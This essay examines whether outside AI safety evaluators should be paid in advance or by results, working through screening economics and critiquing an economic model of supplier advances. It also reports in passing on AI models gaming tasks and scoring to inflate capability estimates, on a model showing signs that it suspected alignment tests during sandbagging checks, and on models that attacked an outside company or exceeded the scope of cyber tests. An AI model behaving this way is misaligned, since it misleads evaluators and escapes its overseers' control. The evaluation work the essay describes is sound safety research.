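# Paying outside AI safety evaluators in advance or by results

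## Who tests AI models from outside, and how they are paid

AI companies, usually called labs, test their new models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and since 2023 several have let outside organisations test the models too. These outside evaluators examine a lab's models, or the lab's own safety claims about them, and report to the lab and often to the public. Labs take part voluntarily. There are few outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists a handful of specialised private ones, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

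Whoever funds evaluators has to decide when to pay them and whether the amount should depend on how the work turns out. Under the terms that evaluators and labs had made public by the end of 2026, the amount almost never depends on the outcome.

### What the work consists of

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside testing. In an independent evaluation, the outside team applies its own methods to an early version of a model and reaches its own conclusion about one area of risk. For GPT-5, teams tested how long the model could work on its own, whether it would deceive its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work in biology and attack computer systems. In a methodology review, the evaluator checks the lab's experiments instead of running its own. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and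 retrain, because the main test was to retrain it for harmful uses, and few organisations outside the big labs have the computers and skill to repeat that. In expert probing, specialists give the model realistic tasks from their own field and judge, for instance, how much it would help a motivated novice.

Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo's *Scheming research* gives the overall finding in one sentence: there was no evidence that the model poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with.

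Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone. Apollo's example is an attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems made on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, much earlier in development than any final test. After details of the attack came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Anthropic made a similar promise. In autumn 2026 both labs began to arrange for embedded evaluators, who work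 inside the lab with some of its internal tools and records.

### What it costs

Evaluators need researchers whom the labs also want to hire, so they have to compete with the labs' salaries. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026 and planned to spend it on a larger team and more research, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

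Computing is the next expense. Many tests now run a model as an agent that uses tools over many steps, and each step consumes tokens, the fragments of text by which labs meter the use of their models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when UK AISI raised the token budget for its simulated hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the top of the range. An evaluator who can afford only the smaller budget may well underestimate what the model could do for a well-funded attacker.

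Outside evaluators also need to protect confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes access controls, logging, physical protection and a formal certification in progress. Evaluators need to secure the test environment too. In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber test, although the test ran in a controlled imitation of a real network.

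Most of these bills fall due before the evaluator has any finding to show.

### Why its quality is hard to judge

The buyer of an evaluation gets a report, and a careless evaluator's report can look much like a careful one's. If the evaluator found nothing dangerous, the report would read the same whether the model had no serious flaw or the evaluator missed one.

Choices of method can also change the result greatly, and few readers would notice them. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 as an example. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a human would need to do them, and its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. METR's staff then reviewed the successes and found that in some of them the model had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator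 that skipped the review could have published the higher number in good faith.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by leading the model to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo also read the records of the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment, against 0% in the comparison condition. This makes the result less reassuring, because a model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

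The lab sees more of this than anyone else, but even it cannot settle the matter, because it brought the evaluator in partly to find what its own staff had missed. Regulators and ordinary readers see much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) judges how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and described what they affected, which helps, but readers still have to take the central judgement largely on trust.

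Comparing evaluators does not help much either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, made this point in October 2026. Evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results difficult to compare. Repeating a test may also require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which labs with closed models do not share.

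The evaluator has a fair idea of how good it is, but the payer does not. Economists call this private information about type, and a plainer name for it is hidden quality.

### The terms at the end of 2026

OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it. It may pay them directly, subsidize their cost of using the models, or both. OpenAI also wrote, "No payment is ever contingent on the results of a third party assessment." The contract excerpts it published with this statement define the evaluator as a supplier, bind it to confidentiality, and require it to submit any publication of its work to OpenAI for review and approval.

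METR is among the organisations that take no money from labs. It says it is funded by donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals, with a small additional income from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* repeats the rule for its risk assessments. METR does accept access to models and "significant free tokens" from companies that include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Given how much the token budget can change a result, this is a substantial contribution in kind. METR can do without it in some cases. Its list of past evaluations marks the ones on DeepSeek and Qwen models as having had no company involvement, and METR needed no permission for these because the developers had released the weights.

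The same rule should cover the six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic gives them equipment, workspace, and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. No separate fee is publicly known, and METR's policy would forbid one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets the condition that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

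OpenAI's terms vary between evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR refuses money from AI labs and will take none from OpenAI for this work.

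*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, starting in early December 2026. Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member beforehand and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside the company. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted version. Transluce will say publicly which requests OpenAI declined.

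Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. It accepts no work whose pay depends on the outcome, and outside its contracts it accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a lab do not work on that lab's evaluation. In January 2026, after publishing these norms, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) reports investment from a group led by the venture firm 50Y, a new product arm that builds monitoring tools for AI agents, and continuing philanthropic support for its governance work and part of its research. It wants to offer the tools first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. A lab could then be buying Apollo's software while Apollo evaluates it, a situation the earlier norms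 do not cover.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month pilot with a team of six inside OpenAI. The fee appears to be undisclosed. Apollo's usual policy suggests that OpenAI pays a market rate, but that is an inference.

Goodfire's fee also appears to be undisclosed, and its role is the least like an outside check. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

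An evaluator that declines a fee can still have other ties to the lab. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with a flat no. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff, and adds that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This last objection seems more serious for the question of payment, because when no money changes hands, access is the main thing a lab gives an evaluator, and the lab can reduce it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that OpenAI's four assessors have very narrow access, that only two of them seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation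 exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

### Where the money comes from

These are the best-documented cases, and they may not be typical. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers more of the field. It traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which labs describe a model's tests and risks, to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, and outside organisations ran the other 166 or so. The same few outside evaluators work with many of the developers, and in some cases a developer funds an organisation that helps to evaluate it. The money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is more concentrated than chance alone would explain.

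The map counts evaluations, so a quick benchmark weighs as much as a months-long investigation, and it includes only disclosed funding. Labs could therefore be paying more than it shows. Other payers may also appear. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a separately governed fund that would pay evaluators as they reach milestones, and Anthropic has promised a proposal on government support by 15 December 2026.

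### Advances, results and screening

An advance is money that the evaluator receives before the work, regardless of the findings. A result-based payment comes after the work, and its amount depends on a stated result. Free tokens and borrowed office space are therefore advances in kind, and a donor's grant that arrives before the research is in effect an advance too. Apollo's market-rate fee also does not depend on its findings, but its published policy does not specify whether the fee is paid before or after the work.

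An example with invented numbers shows why the difference could matter. A lab deliberately puts a fault into a model and asks an evaluator to find it. The search costs any evaluator $100,000 in salaries and computing. A reliable evaluator finds the fault 80% of the time and an unreliable one 20% of the time. Each evaluator knows whether it is reliable, but the lab does not.

If the lab offers $120,000 in advance, both kinds of evaluator accept, because each clears $20,000 after costs of $100,000. The lab learns nothing about which kind it has hired. If it instead offers nothing in advance and $150,000 if the evaluator finds the fault, the reliable evaluator can expect 0.8 × $150,000 = $120,000, so it still clears $20,000 on average. The unreliable one can expect only 0.2 × $150,000 = $30,000, which is less than its costs, so it refuses. Offering terms that reliable evaluators accept and unreliable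 ones refuse is called screening. The drawback is that the reliable evaluator must cover its $100,000 costs before it is paid, and one time in five it never gets that money back. An economic model published in 2026 covers this trade-off in general form.

Screening means choosing a good evaluator, which people easily confuse with making an evaluator work hard. Suppose the reliable evaluator finds the fault 80% of the time if its staff read the model's transcripts by hand, and 50% of the time if they do not. Reading them raises its expected payment by 0.3 × $150,000 = $45,000, so it will do the reading if the extra hours cost less than that. The lab would benefit from this effort even if it already knew that it had hired the best evaluator. Screening affects which evaluators take the job in the first place, and it would be useful even if all of them always worked as hard as they could. Economists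 call the problem of who accepts the terms adverse selection, and the problem of how they behave afterwards moral hazard. Evidence that bonuses make people work harder does not show that bonuses attract better people.

Fees for AI evaluation include very little of either kind of incentive. Caution is understandable, because a lab that paid more for clean reports would tend to get them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the minimum conditions evaluators themselves have proposed cover contingent pay. But the statements by OpenAI and Apollo, taken literally, also seem to exclude the $150,000 in the example, which the evaluator earns by finding a fault the lab already knows about, with no reward for calling the model safe. If a lab cannot tell beforehand which evaluators are reliable, does it give up a way of telling them apart by offering them all the same terms whatever they find?

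## What an advance and a result-based payment each reveal

Large manufacturers can usually borrow more cheaply than their small suppliers, yet many advance only part of the working capital their suppliers need and pay the rest of the price after delivery. *The Screening Cost of Liquidity* (Sun, 2026) explains this as a way to tell good suppliers from bad ones. If the manufacturer advances all the money, bad suppliers want the contract at least as much as good ones, so it learns nothing from a supplier's acceptance. If part of the payment depends on how the work turns out, good suppliers can expect more from the contract than bad ones. Sun's model is about suppliers, start-ups funded by venture capital, and divisions of large companies, and does not cover AI.

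### The set-up

A payer wants to hire a supplier for a job. The supplier knows its own quality, which Sun calls its type and writes as θ (theta). The payer knows only how quality is spread among potential suppliers. A better supplier produces more value for the payer, V(θ), but also has a higher private cost, c(θ), possibly because good people can earn more elsewhere. Value rises faster than cost, so the payer still prefers the better supplier.

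The supplier needs working capital K to start the job and has none. The payer can advance any part of K, written a. The supplier borrows the rest, ℓ = K − a, from outside lenders at an extra cost Φ(ℓ) (phi), the outside finance cost. Φ is zero if the supplier borrows nothing, and each additional dollar costs at least as much to borrow as the one before. R measures how expensive outside borrowing is.

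When the job is done, both sides see a checkable result, x, such as a quality score or the number of units that passed inspection. Luck affects x, but better suppliers get higher results on average, and μ(θ) (mu) is the average result of a supplier of type θ. The payer pays b for every unit of x. Sun also allows a flat sum at the end, whatever the result, but shows that the payer would never use it, because paying that money in advance saves the supplier some borrowing.

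Lenders will not lend against the result-based payment, which Sun calls non-pledgeable, so only the advance reduces what the supplier has to borrow. Lenders may be unable to observe the result, for example, or may fear that the payer will persuade the supplier to accept less. The supplier also has limited liability, so after a bad result the payer can pay it nothing but cannot demand money back.

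### Why only the result-based payment separates

A supplier of type θ that accepts the contract can expect

U(θ) = a + bμ(θ) − c(θ) − Φ(K − a).

The evaluator gets the advance and, on average, b times its typical result. It bears its private cost and the cost of borrowing whatever the payer does not advance. If its expected net payoff, U(θ), is below zero, it refuses.

The advance appears twice in this formula, as income and as a saving on borrowing, but neither term contains θ. An extra dollar of advance is therefore worth exactly as much to the worst supplier as to the best. To see how the contract treats different types, take the slope of U with respect to θ:

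U′(θ) = bμ′(θ) − c′(θ).

The advance does not affect how much more one supplier gains than another. A slightly better supplier earns bμ′ more from its better results but spends c′ more to produce them, and the payer controls only the first amount. Good suppliers gain more from the contract than bad ones only if b is larger than c′/μ′, the extra cost of quality per unit of extra result.

If the payer sets b to zero, the slope is −c′, so a supplier's payoff falls as quality rises. The contract then attracts the lowest-quality suppliers most strongly, because the best have the highest costs and the same income as everyone else. Sun's text at one point describes the payoff under a pure advance as flat, but the formula and Sun's own graph both show it falling with quality.

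In Sun's numerical example, a partial advance with no payment for results attracts only the worst suppliers. Supplier types θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the job needs K = 1 in funding, and both the average result and the private cost equal θ. Raising ℓ from outside costs Rℓ²/2. Suppose R = 1 and the payer advances half the money and pays nothing for results. Every supplier receives 0.5 and loses 0.125 on its loan, so it keeps 0.375 − θ after its private cost. Suppliers with θ below 0.375, the bottom three-eighths of the market, accept, and all the better ones refuse. If the payer advances the full amount instead, everyone accepts, but the worst supplier gains 1 and the best gains nothing.

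Paying by results also has a cost to the payer. When b is above c′/μ′, a good supplier receives more than it would need to take the job. The payer cannot reduce this excess, called the information rent, because it doesn't know the supplier's type. In the example, if the worst supplier just breaks even and b is 1.5, a supplier of type 0.8 earns 0.4 above its costs.

### What Sun concludes

Sun's main result is that the payer should advance part of the working money, make the supplier borrow the rest even though the payer could lend it more cheaply, and pay for results on top. According to Sun, the payer should keep raising the advance until the borrowing cost saved by one more dollar equals what the payer loses because the resulting flatter contract screens suppliers less well. As a rule of thumb, the payer should stop when the supplier's marginal borrowing rate equals the screening return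 on another dollar of result-based pay, for example when both are 8%.

The mixed contract is better than a pure advance, which does not screen suppliers, and better than pure result-based pay, which makes the supplier borrow all the money it needs. Which pure contract is better depends on the cost of borrowing, R. When borrowing is free, pure result-based pay is better. As R rises, the supplier needs more compensation for its loans under result-based pay, while a pure advance is unaffected, so the advance is better once R passes some threshold.

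Sun also lists four cases in which there is no longer anything to trade off:

- If outside finance costs nothing, the supplier can wait for its money at no loss, and the advance has no job to do.
- If lenders will lend freely against the result-based payment, that payment supplies working money as well as an advance does.
- If the supplier can be made to repay, the payer can advance everything and claw some of it back after a bad result.
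- If the result has nothing to do with quality, paying for it cannot separate anyone.

Sun predicts that suppliers who face more expensive credit should get larger advances, and that a more informative result should shift pay from the advance towards results. In an extension to repeated dealings, the advance grows as the payer learns about the supplier.

### Recomputing the example

In the numerical example, Sun gives an optimal advance of 17% of the working money at R = 0.5, 27% at R = 1 and 54% at R = 5. The arithmetic is right, but the percentages don't measure what Sun thinks they do.

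Sun finds the advance by requiring the worst supplier, θ = 0, to break even exactly. This supplier has no private cost, and its average result is zero, so it earns nothing from b however large b is. All it gets from the contract is the advance, and all it loses is the cost of its loan. It breaks even when the two are equal:

a = R(1 − a)²/2.

This becomes Rℓ²/2 + ℓ − 1 = 0 in terms of the amount borrowed, ℓ = 1 − a. The positive solution is ℓ = (−1 + √(1 + 2R))/R. At R = 1, ℓ is √3 − 1, or about 0.73, so the advance is about 0.27. The same formula gives the other percentages.

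Sun's general argument relies on a trade-off between b and the advance. A higher b gives the worst supplier more, so the payer must lower the advance to keep that supplier at break-even. Sun derives the rate of this trade-off as μ/(1 + Φ′), where μ is taken at the worst supplier and Φ′ is the cost of borrowing one more dollar. But in the example this μ is zero, so the rate is also zero and the advance stays at 27% whatever level of b the payer sets.

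Put the break-even advance back into the payoff, and the advance and the loan cost cancel for every type, since neither depends on θ. What remains is

U(θ) = (b − 1)θ.

If b is below 1, every supplier except the very worst loses money and refuses. If b is above 1, every supplier except the very worst makes money, and all of them accept. At exactly 1, they all break even. So at Sun's advance, no value of b makes good suppliers accept and bad ones refuse.

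To make bad suppliers refuse, the payer has to advance less than 27%. The worst supplier then loses money by accepting, while a good one can make up the loss through its results. The percentages are best read as ceilings on what a payer can advance before the worst supplier profits from the advance itself. The ceiling rises with R simply because more expensive loans use up more of the advance. The percentages do not come from weighing finance costs against information rent. At R = 1, the left side of Sun's balancing condition, the cost of borrowing one more dollar, is 0.73. The rent on the other side is zero or close to it, because the payer does best to set b at 1 or just above.

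### Why the rent disappears

The rent is zero in the example because cost and average result happen to be the same function of quality. Paying 1 per unit of result refunds each supplier's private cost on average, so the payer doesn't need to know that cost.

Riordan and Sappington (1988), in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information*, worked out when a public signal that arrives after the fact and is correlated with a seller's costs makes the seller's private knowledge of them harmless to the buyer. Danau and Vinella (2018), in *On the Optimal Use of Correlated Information in Contractual Design*, summarise the scheme. The seller reports its type and in effect receives a lottery ticket, which pays a reward for one particular signal and imposes the same penalty for all the others. A truthful seller breaks even on the ticket on average, while one that lies loses money. A seller that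 cares only about average income therefore has no reason to lie, and the buyer keeps the whole surplus.

*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) describes results of this kind as a puzzle for the theory, because they suggest that private information is often worth nothing to the people who hold it. It lists reasons why full extraction may fail in practice, including limited liability, risk aversion, tight budgets and collusion. Limited liability bears most directly on Sun's model, because the lottery works by threatening losses, and that threat is weak if the supplier cannot be made to pay. Danau and Vinella find that when the largest loss the agent can bear is below a cut-off, the payer has to distort the contract or concede a rent. A more informative signal makes it easier to avoid both.

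Sun's example needs no penalties because cost and result match so closely. A small change, making the private cost θ² instead of θ, brings the rent back. With the worst supplier at break-even, b must be at least 1 or the best supplier will refuse. At b = 1, a supplier of type θ earns θ − θ², which is zero at both ends of the range and 0.25 in the middle. The payer overpays the suppliers in between to keep the best one. Real costs and results have no reason to match exactly, so some rent of this sort seems likely wherever anyone pays by results, though the example gives no guide to its size.

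### Errors in the general argument

The derivation of the general theorem also has problems, separate from those in the example.

The payer's gain from a supplier is the value produced minus the payer's total payments, which equal the supplier's private cost, finance cost and rent combined. That sum already includes the advance, but Sun subtracts the advance again after subtracting the costs and rent. Sun's formula for the rent also uses bμ′ instead of the slope derived earlier, bμ′ − c′, so it includes the supplier's extra income but omits its extra cost. The omitted term depends on which suppliers the payer hires, and therefore on the contract, but Sun treats it as a constant that cannot affect the choice of contract.

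In Sun's expression for the payer's value, a higher b raises both the rent and the finance cost. For a given set of hired suppliers, its only advantage is that it reduces the advance, which Sun subtracts twice. Once the advance is counted correctly, nothing in the expression favours a higher b. Sun describes the cost of a larger advance as the extra rent from a flatter contract, but by the same formula a flatter contract leaves a given set of suppliers with less rent.

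The slope of U still gives a good reason to pay for results. When b is below c′/μ′, good suppliers gain less from the contract than bad ones, so the payer must either overpay the bad ones or lose the good ones. Sun's expression leaves this out because it only requires that the worst supplier be willing to accept, but when b is low, the best supplier is the most likely to refuse.

The link to real contracts is also weaker than Sun suggests. Sun takes 5–15% of working capital as a plausible cost of outside finance for a supplier over a production cycle, and says this implies an R between 0.5 and 3. But in the example, R = 0.5 already gives a finance cost of 17%, and R = 3 gives 45%. Because the break-even advance equals the finance cost, a cost of 5–15% would mean an advance of 5–15%. The advances Sun wants to explain are well above that, at 20–40% in trade credit and a median first round of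 about 35% of committed capital in venture deals.

The payoff formula adds the advance as income but never subtracts K, the working money. This makes sense if c(θ) already includes K, but in the example c starts at 0 while K is 1. The only other reading is that the supplier gets the money back at the end of the job, like a deposit. If the supplier instead spends it for good, as an evaluator spends money on salaries, the worst supplier is left with a − 1 − Φ(1 − a), which is below zero for any advance short of 100%. The payer could then advance almost all the working money and the worst supplier would still not gain by accepting.

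### What survives

Only result-based pay separates good suppliers from bad, because money paid regardless of the result is worth the same to every supplier. This follows directly from the payoff formula, and none of these problems affects it. It holds however quality is distributed among suppliers and whatever finance costs.

The mixed contract also remains superior in the example, though this requires a different argument. The following values come from the payoff formulas, with V = 2θ and R = 1. The payer's gain is an average over all the suppliers it might approach, with refusals counted as zero.

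| Contract | Advance (a) | Pay per unit of result (b) | Who accepts | Payer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure advance | 1 | 0 | Everyone | 0 |
| Results only | 0 | 1.69 | The best 28% | 0.07 |
| Mixed | 0.2664 | 1.01 | The best 73% | 0.26 |

The mixed contract sets the advance slightly below the break-even level and b slightly above 1. Screening costs the payer almost nothing here, because the suppliers who refuse the contract are roughly those the payer would lose money on, and the best supplier earns a rent of less than 0.01. Most of the payer's loss, compared with the case where it could see quality and finance the whole job itself, comes from the supplier's borrowing.

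The pure advance is worth zero to the payer because every supplier accepts it, even one with θ = 0.1. Sun arrives at 0.25 by letting the payer hire only suppliers whose value exceeds the advance, those with θ above 0.5, but the payer can't see θ.

This correction affects the claim that a pure advance wins once outside finance is expensive enough. With V = 2θ, a pure advance never wins. From R = 2, pure result-based pay is no longer worth offering, and both contracts are worth nothing. With V = 3θ, which Sun also considers, hiring everyone at a full advance brings the payer 0.5 on average. Pure result-based pay brings 1 when borrowing is free, falls below 0.5 at about R = 0.67, and is worth nothing from R = 4. The claim therefore holds when the average supplier is worth hiring, but a payer facing a market full of bad suppliers should not rely on it.

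In the same high-value case, where R = 5, the payer faces a real trade-off between finance and rent. With Sun's optimal advance of 54%, it can gain at most about 0.535. If it instead advances 80% and pays only 0.3 per unit of result, it gains 0.55. Every supplier accepts this second contract, so it no longer screens anyone out, and the worst supplier ends up with 0.7. The payer overpays bad suppliers because making good ones borrow would cost even more, but it still pays the bad ones less than it would with a full advance.

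Even here, some result-based pay is worth including. When the finance cost is quadratic, the first few dollars cost a supplier almost nothing to borrow, and moving those dollars from the advance to the result-based payment takes money mainly from bad suppliers. The mixed contract therefore beats a full advance at any R in the example, although the gain shrinks as R grows.

The four cases in which the trade-off disappears also hold up, and the one about repayment is easy to check. Suppose the payer advances all of K = 1 and makes a final payment of x − 1, so that the supplier repays money whenever the result x is below 1. No supplier borrows, and each breaks even on average. The payer gains 0.5, the maximum possible, compared with 0.26 under the mixed contract above. The mixed contract loses nearly half the possible gain because the supplier cannot be made to pay money back.

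The example supports the prediction that more expensive credit leads to larger advances, but not the prediction about more informative results. If the average result were 2θ instead of θ, the payer would halve b and leave the advance unchanged.

Sun's claim that cheaper loans for a supplier can leave the payer worse off does not hold up. Sun argues that when two suppliers' work is worth more together than apart, cheaper loans for one can leave the payer up to 15% worse off, because the payer then takes on weaker suppliers on the other side and pays them more rent. If Sun were right, a government or donor that helped all of a firm's suppliers to borrow could reduce the value of every one of them.

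If outside loans become cheaper for suppliers, the payer benefits as long as it was already paying an advance and is free to rewrite its contracts. It can lower the advance until each supplier is exactly as well off as before, and keep the result-based payment, b, the same. The same suppliers then accept and produce the same results, but the payer spends less. Another contract may benefit the payer even more, so this saving is the least it can gain. This holds with one supplier or several.

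### The older theory of lawyers' fees

The idea that capable people will accept riskier pay is much older than Sun's paper, and economists worked it out most fully for lawyers. Many American lawyers take injury cases for a contingent fee, which is a share of whatever the client recovers and nothing if the case fails. Rubinfeld and Scotchmer (1993), in *Contingent Fees for Attorneys*, argued that a highly able lawyer can signal her ability by working for a relatively high percentage, since she expects to win more. But the client may also have private information about her case. If she knows it is strong, she prefers to pay a high fixed fee and give up only a small percentage, while a client with a weak case would rather share the risk. A high percentage can therefore signal a good lawyer if the lawyer proposed it, or a weak case if the client did. Sun's model avoids this complication because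 only the supplier has private information.

Clients seem able to use fees to screen out low-quality lawyers when someone sets the problem out for them. *Contingent fee caps, screening, and the quality of legal services* (Cotten and Santore, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which most people playing clients could design fees that low-quality lawyers would turn down. The quality of the legal services they got went up. A cap on the lawyer's percentage made such contracts less common, even when it was set too high to rule any of them out.

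Zamir, Medina and Segal (2013), in *Who Benefits from the Uniformity of Contingent Fee Rates?*, object that screening models of this kind assume a client knows what her claim would be worth with each type of lawyer, which most clients don't. Lawyers also hardly vary their percentages. By one estimate that Zamir and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of cases have a single fixed percentage, and in 88% of those it is 33%. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar (2026), in *Competition and Contingency Fees*, likewise find that lawyers of varying quality charge nearly the same share. Only 4.4% of the 500 injury lawyers' websites they examined gave any information about the usual fee. Clients therefore can't learn much about a lawyer's quality from a percentage that hardly varies and that they rarely see in advance.

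Zamir and colleagues think the uniform rate may still help clients. In their model, as in Sun's, better lawyers cost more because they can earn more per hour on other cases. A lawyer takes a case only if one-third of what she expects to win is at least what she could earn on other cases in the same time. The uniform rate therefore works as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The client sees which lawyers find the case worth taking and can pick the best of them if she has some idea, from another source, of how they rank.

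## Checking whether the model fits an AI evaluator

Sun's advice to hold back part of the working money depends on how suppliers earn, borrow and lose money. AI evaluators differ from component makers in all three respects, and they differ a good deal from one another.

### Money kept and money spent

Sun's payoff formula counts the advance as income, but an evaluator spends it on salaries and computing. Reworking the formula for this case, which Sun does not cover, only takes one more term. Subtract K as an expense:

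U(θ) = a + bμ(θ) − K − c(θ) − Φ(K − a).

If the lab advances everything, so that a = K, the advance and the expense cancel. The finance cost is zero too, because the evaluator borrows nothing. What remains is

U(θ) = bμ(θ) − c(θ).

An evaluator accepts if b is at least c(θ)/μ(θ), its private cost per unit of expected result. If reliable evaluators have the lower ratio, the lab can pay the full cost of the job in advance and still hire only reliable ones by setting b between the two ratios, so there is no trade-off between finance and screening.

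In the planted-fault example, the search costs $100,000, and the chance of finding the fault is 80% for a reliable evaluator and 20% for an unreliable one. Suppose either evaluator would also lose $20,000 by turning down other work, which the advance does not cover. The lab advances the full $100,000 and adds a $30,000 bonus for finding the fault. The reliable evaluator expects 0.8 × $30,000 = $24,000 from the bonus, for a net gain of $4,000. The unreliable one expects $6,000, for a net loss of $14,000, so it refuses. Any bonus between $25,000 and $100,000 would lead the reliable evaluator to accept and the unreliable one to refuse.

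The reliable evaluator's staff can probably earn more elsewhere, which raises its private cost. The lab can still set a bonus that attracts only the reliable evaluator if that cost is less than four times the unreliable one's, since the reliable evaluator is four times as likely to find the fault. An unreliable evaluator with idle staff gives up nothing by taking the job, so any bonus attracts it. To deter it, the lab would have to advance, say, $80,000 and leave the evaluator to put in $20,000 of its own.

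All this assumes that the evaluator spends the whole advance on the search. Suppose the unreliable evaluator spends only $30,000, keeps $70,000, and has a 5% chance of finding the fault. It expects $1,500 from the bonus and still gives up $20,000 of other work, so it gains $51,500. It would take the job even without a bonus, so cutting the bonus doesn't help. In general, an evaluator that can keep an amount p out of a full advance earns p + bμ − c, where the money it keeps counts as income, as in the original formula. Because b cannot be negative, no bonus will keep the unreliable evaluator out once p exceeds c. Reliable evaluators face the same temptation, so the lab could also hire a good evaluator and still get a poor search. A nonprofit has no owners to take the unspent money, but it can still move that money to research it cares about more.

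Support in kind is harder for an evaluator to divert than cash. Sun cites a 2004 model of trade credit by Burkart and Ellingsen, in which lending goods instead of cash solves the problem of diversion. An evaluator can't use a desk in a lab's office anywhere else, and access to an unreleased model is of little use outside the work on that model. General credit for a lab's public models is closer to cash. METR uses its free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, so a lab that provides them is supporting more than evaluations. Such credit is also valuable to outsiders. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit.

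Salaries are a large part of an evaluator's costs, and a lab cannot easily supply them in kind. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries and executive pay, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. A lab that wants to advance the full cost therefore needs a way to check who worked on the evaluation and for how long. This is easier with embedded evaluators, who work in the lab's offices and on its systems.

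### What outside money costs an evaluator

If evaluators can get working money cheaply elsewhere, the lab loses little by not paying them in advance. The best-funded nonprofits probably can get it. METR received $13.6 million in 2024, nearly all of it in donations, and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, or about eight months' spending, according to ProPublica. That October, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a charitable funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), each of its main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. With the $71 million in commitments it has since reported, METR could wait for a $100,000 fee without much trouble.

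FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, also secured over $30 million for 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also supports FAR.AI. These organisations still have high costs. METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" in *Careers*, and the highest salary in its 2024 filing was about $244,000, so $100,000 would cover that salary for about five months. But grants carry no interest, so by Sun's measure outside finance costs these groups little money, and the main burden is the time they spend raising it.

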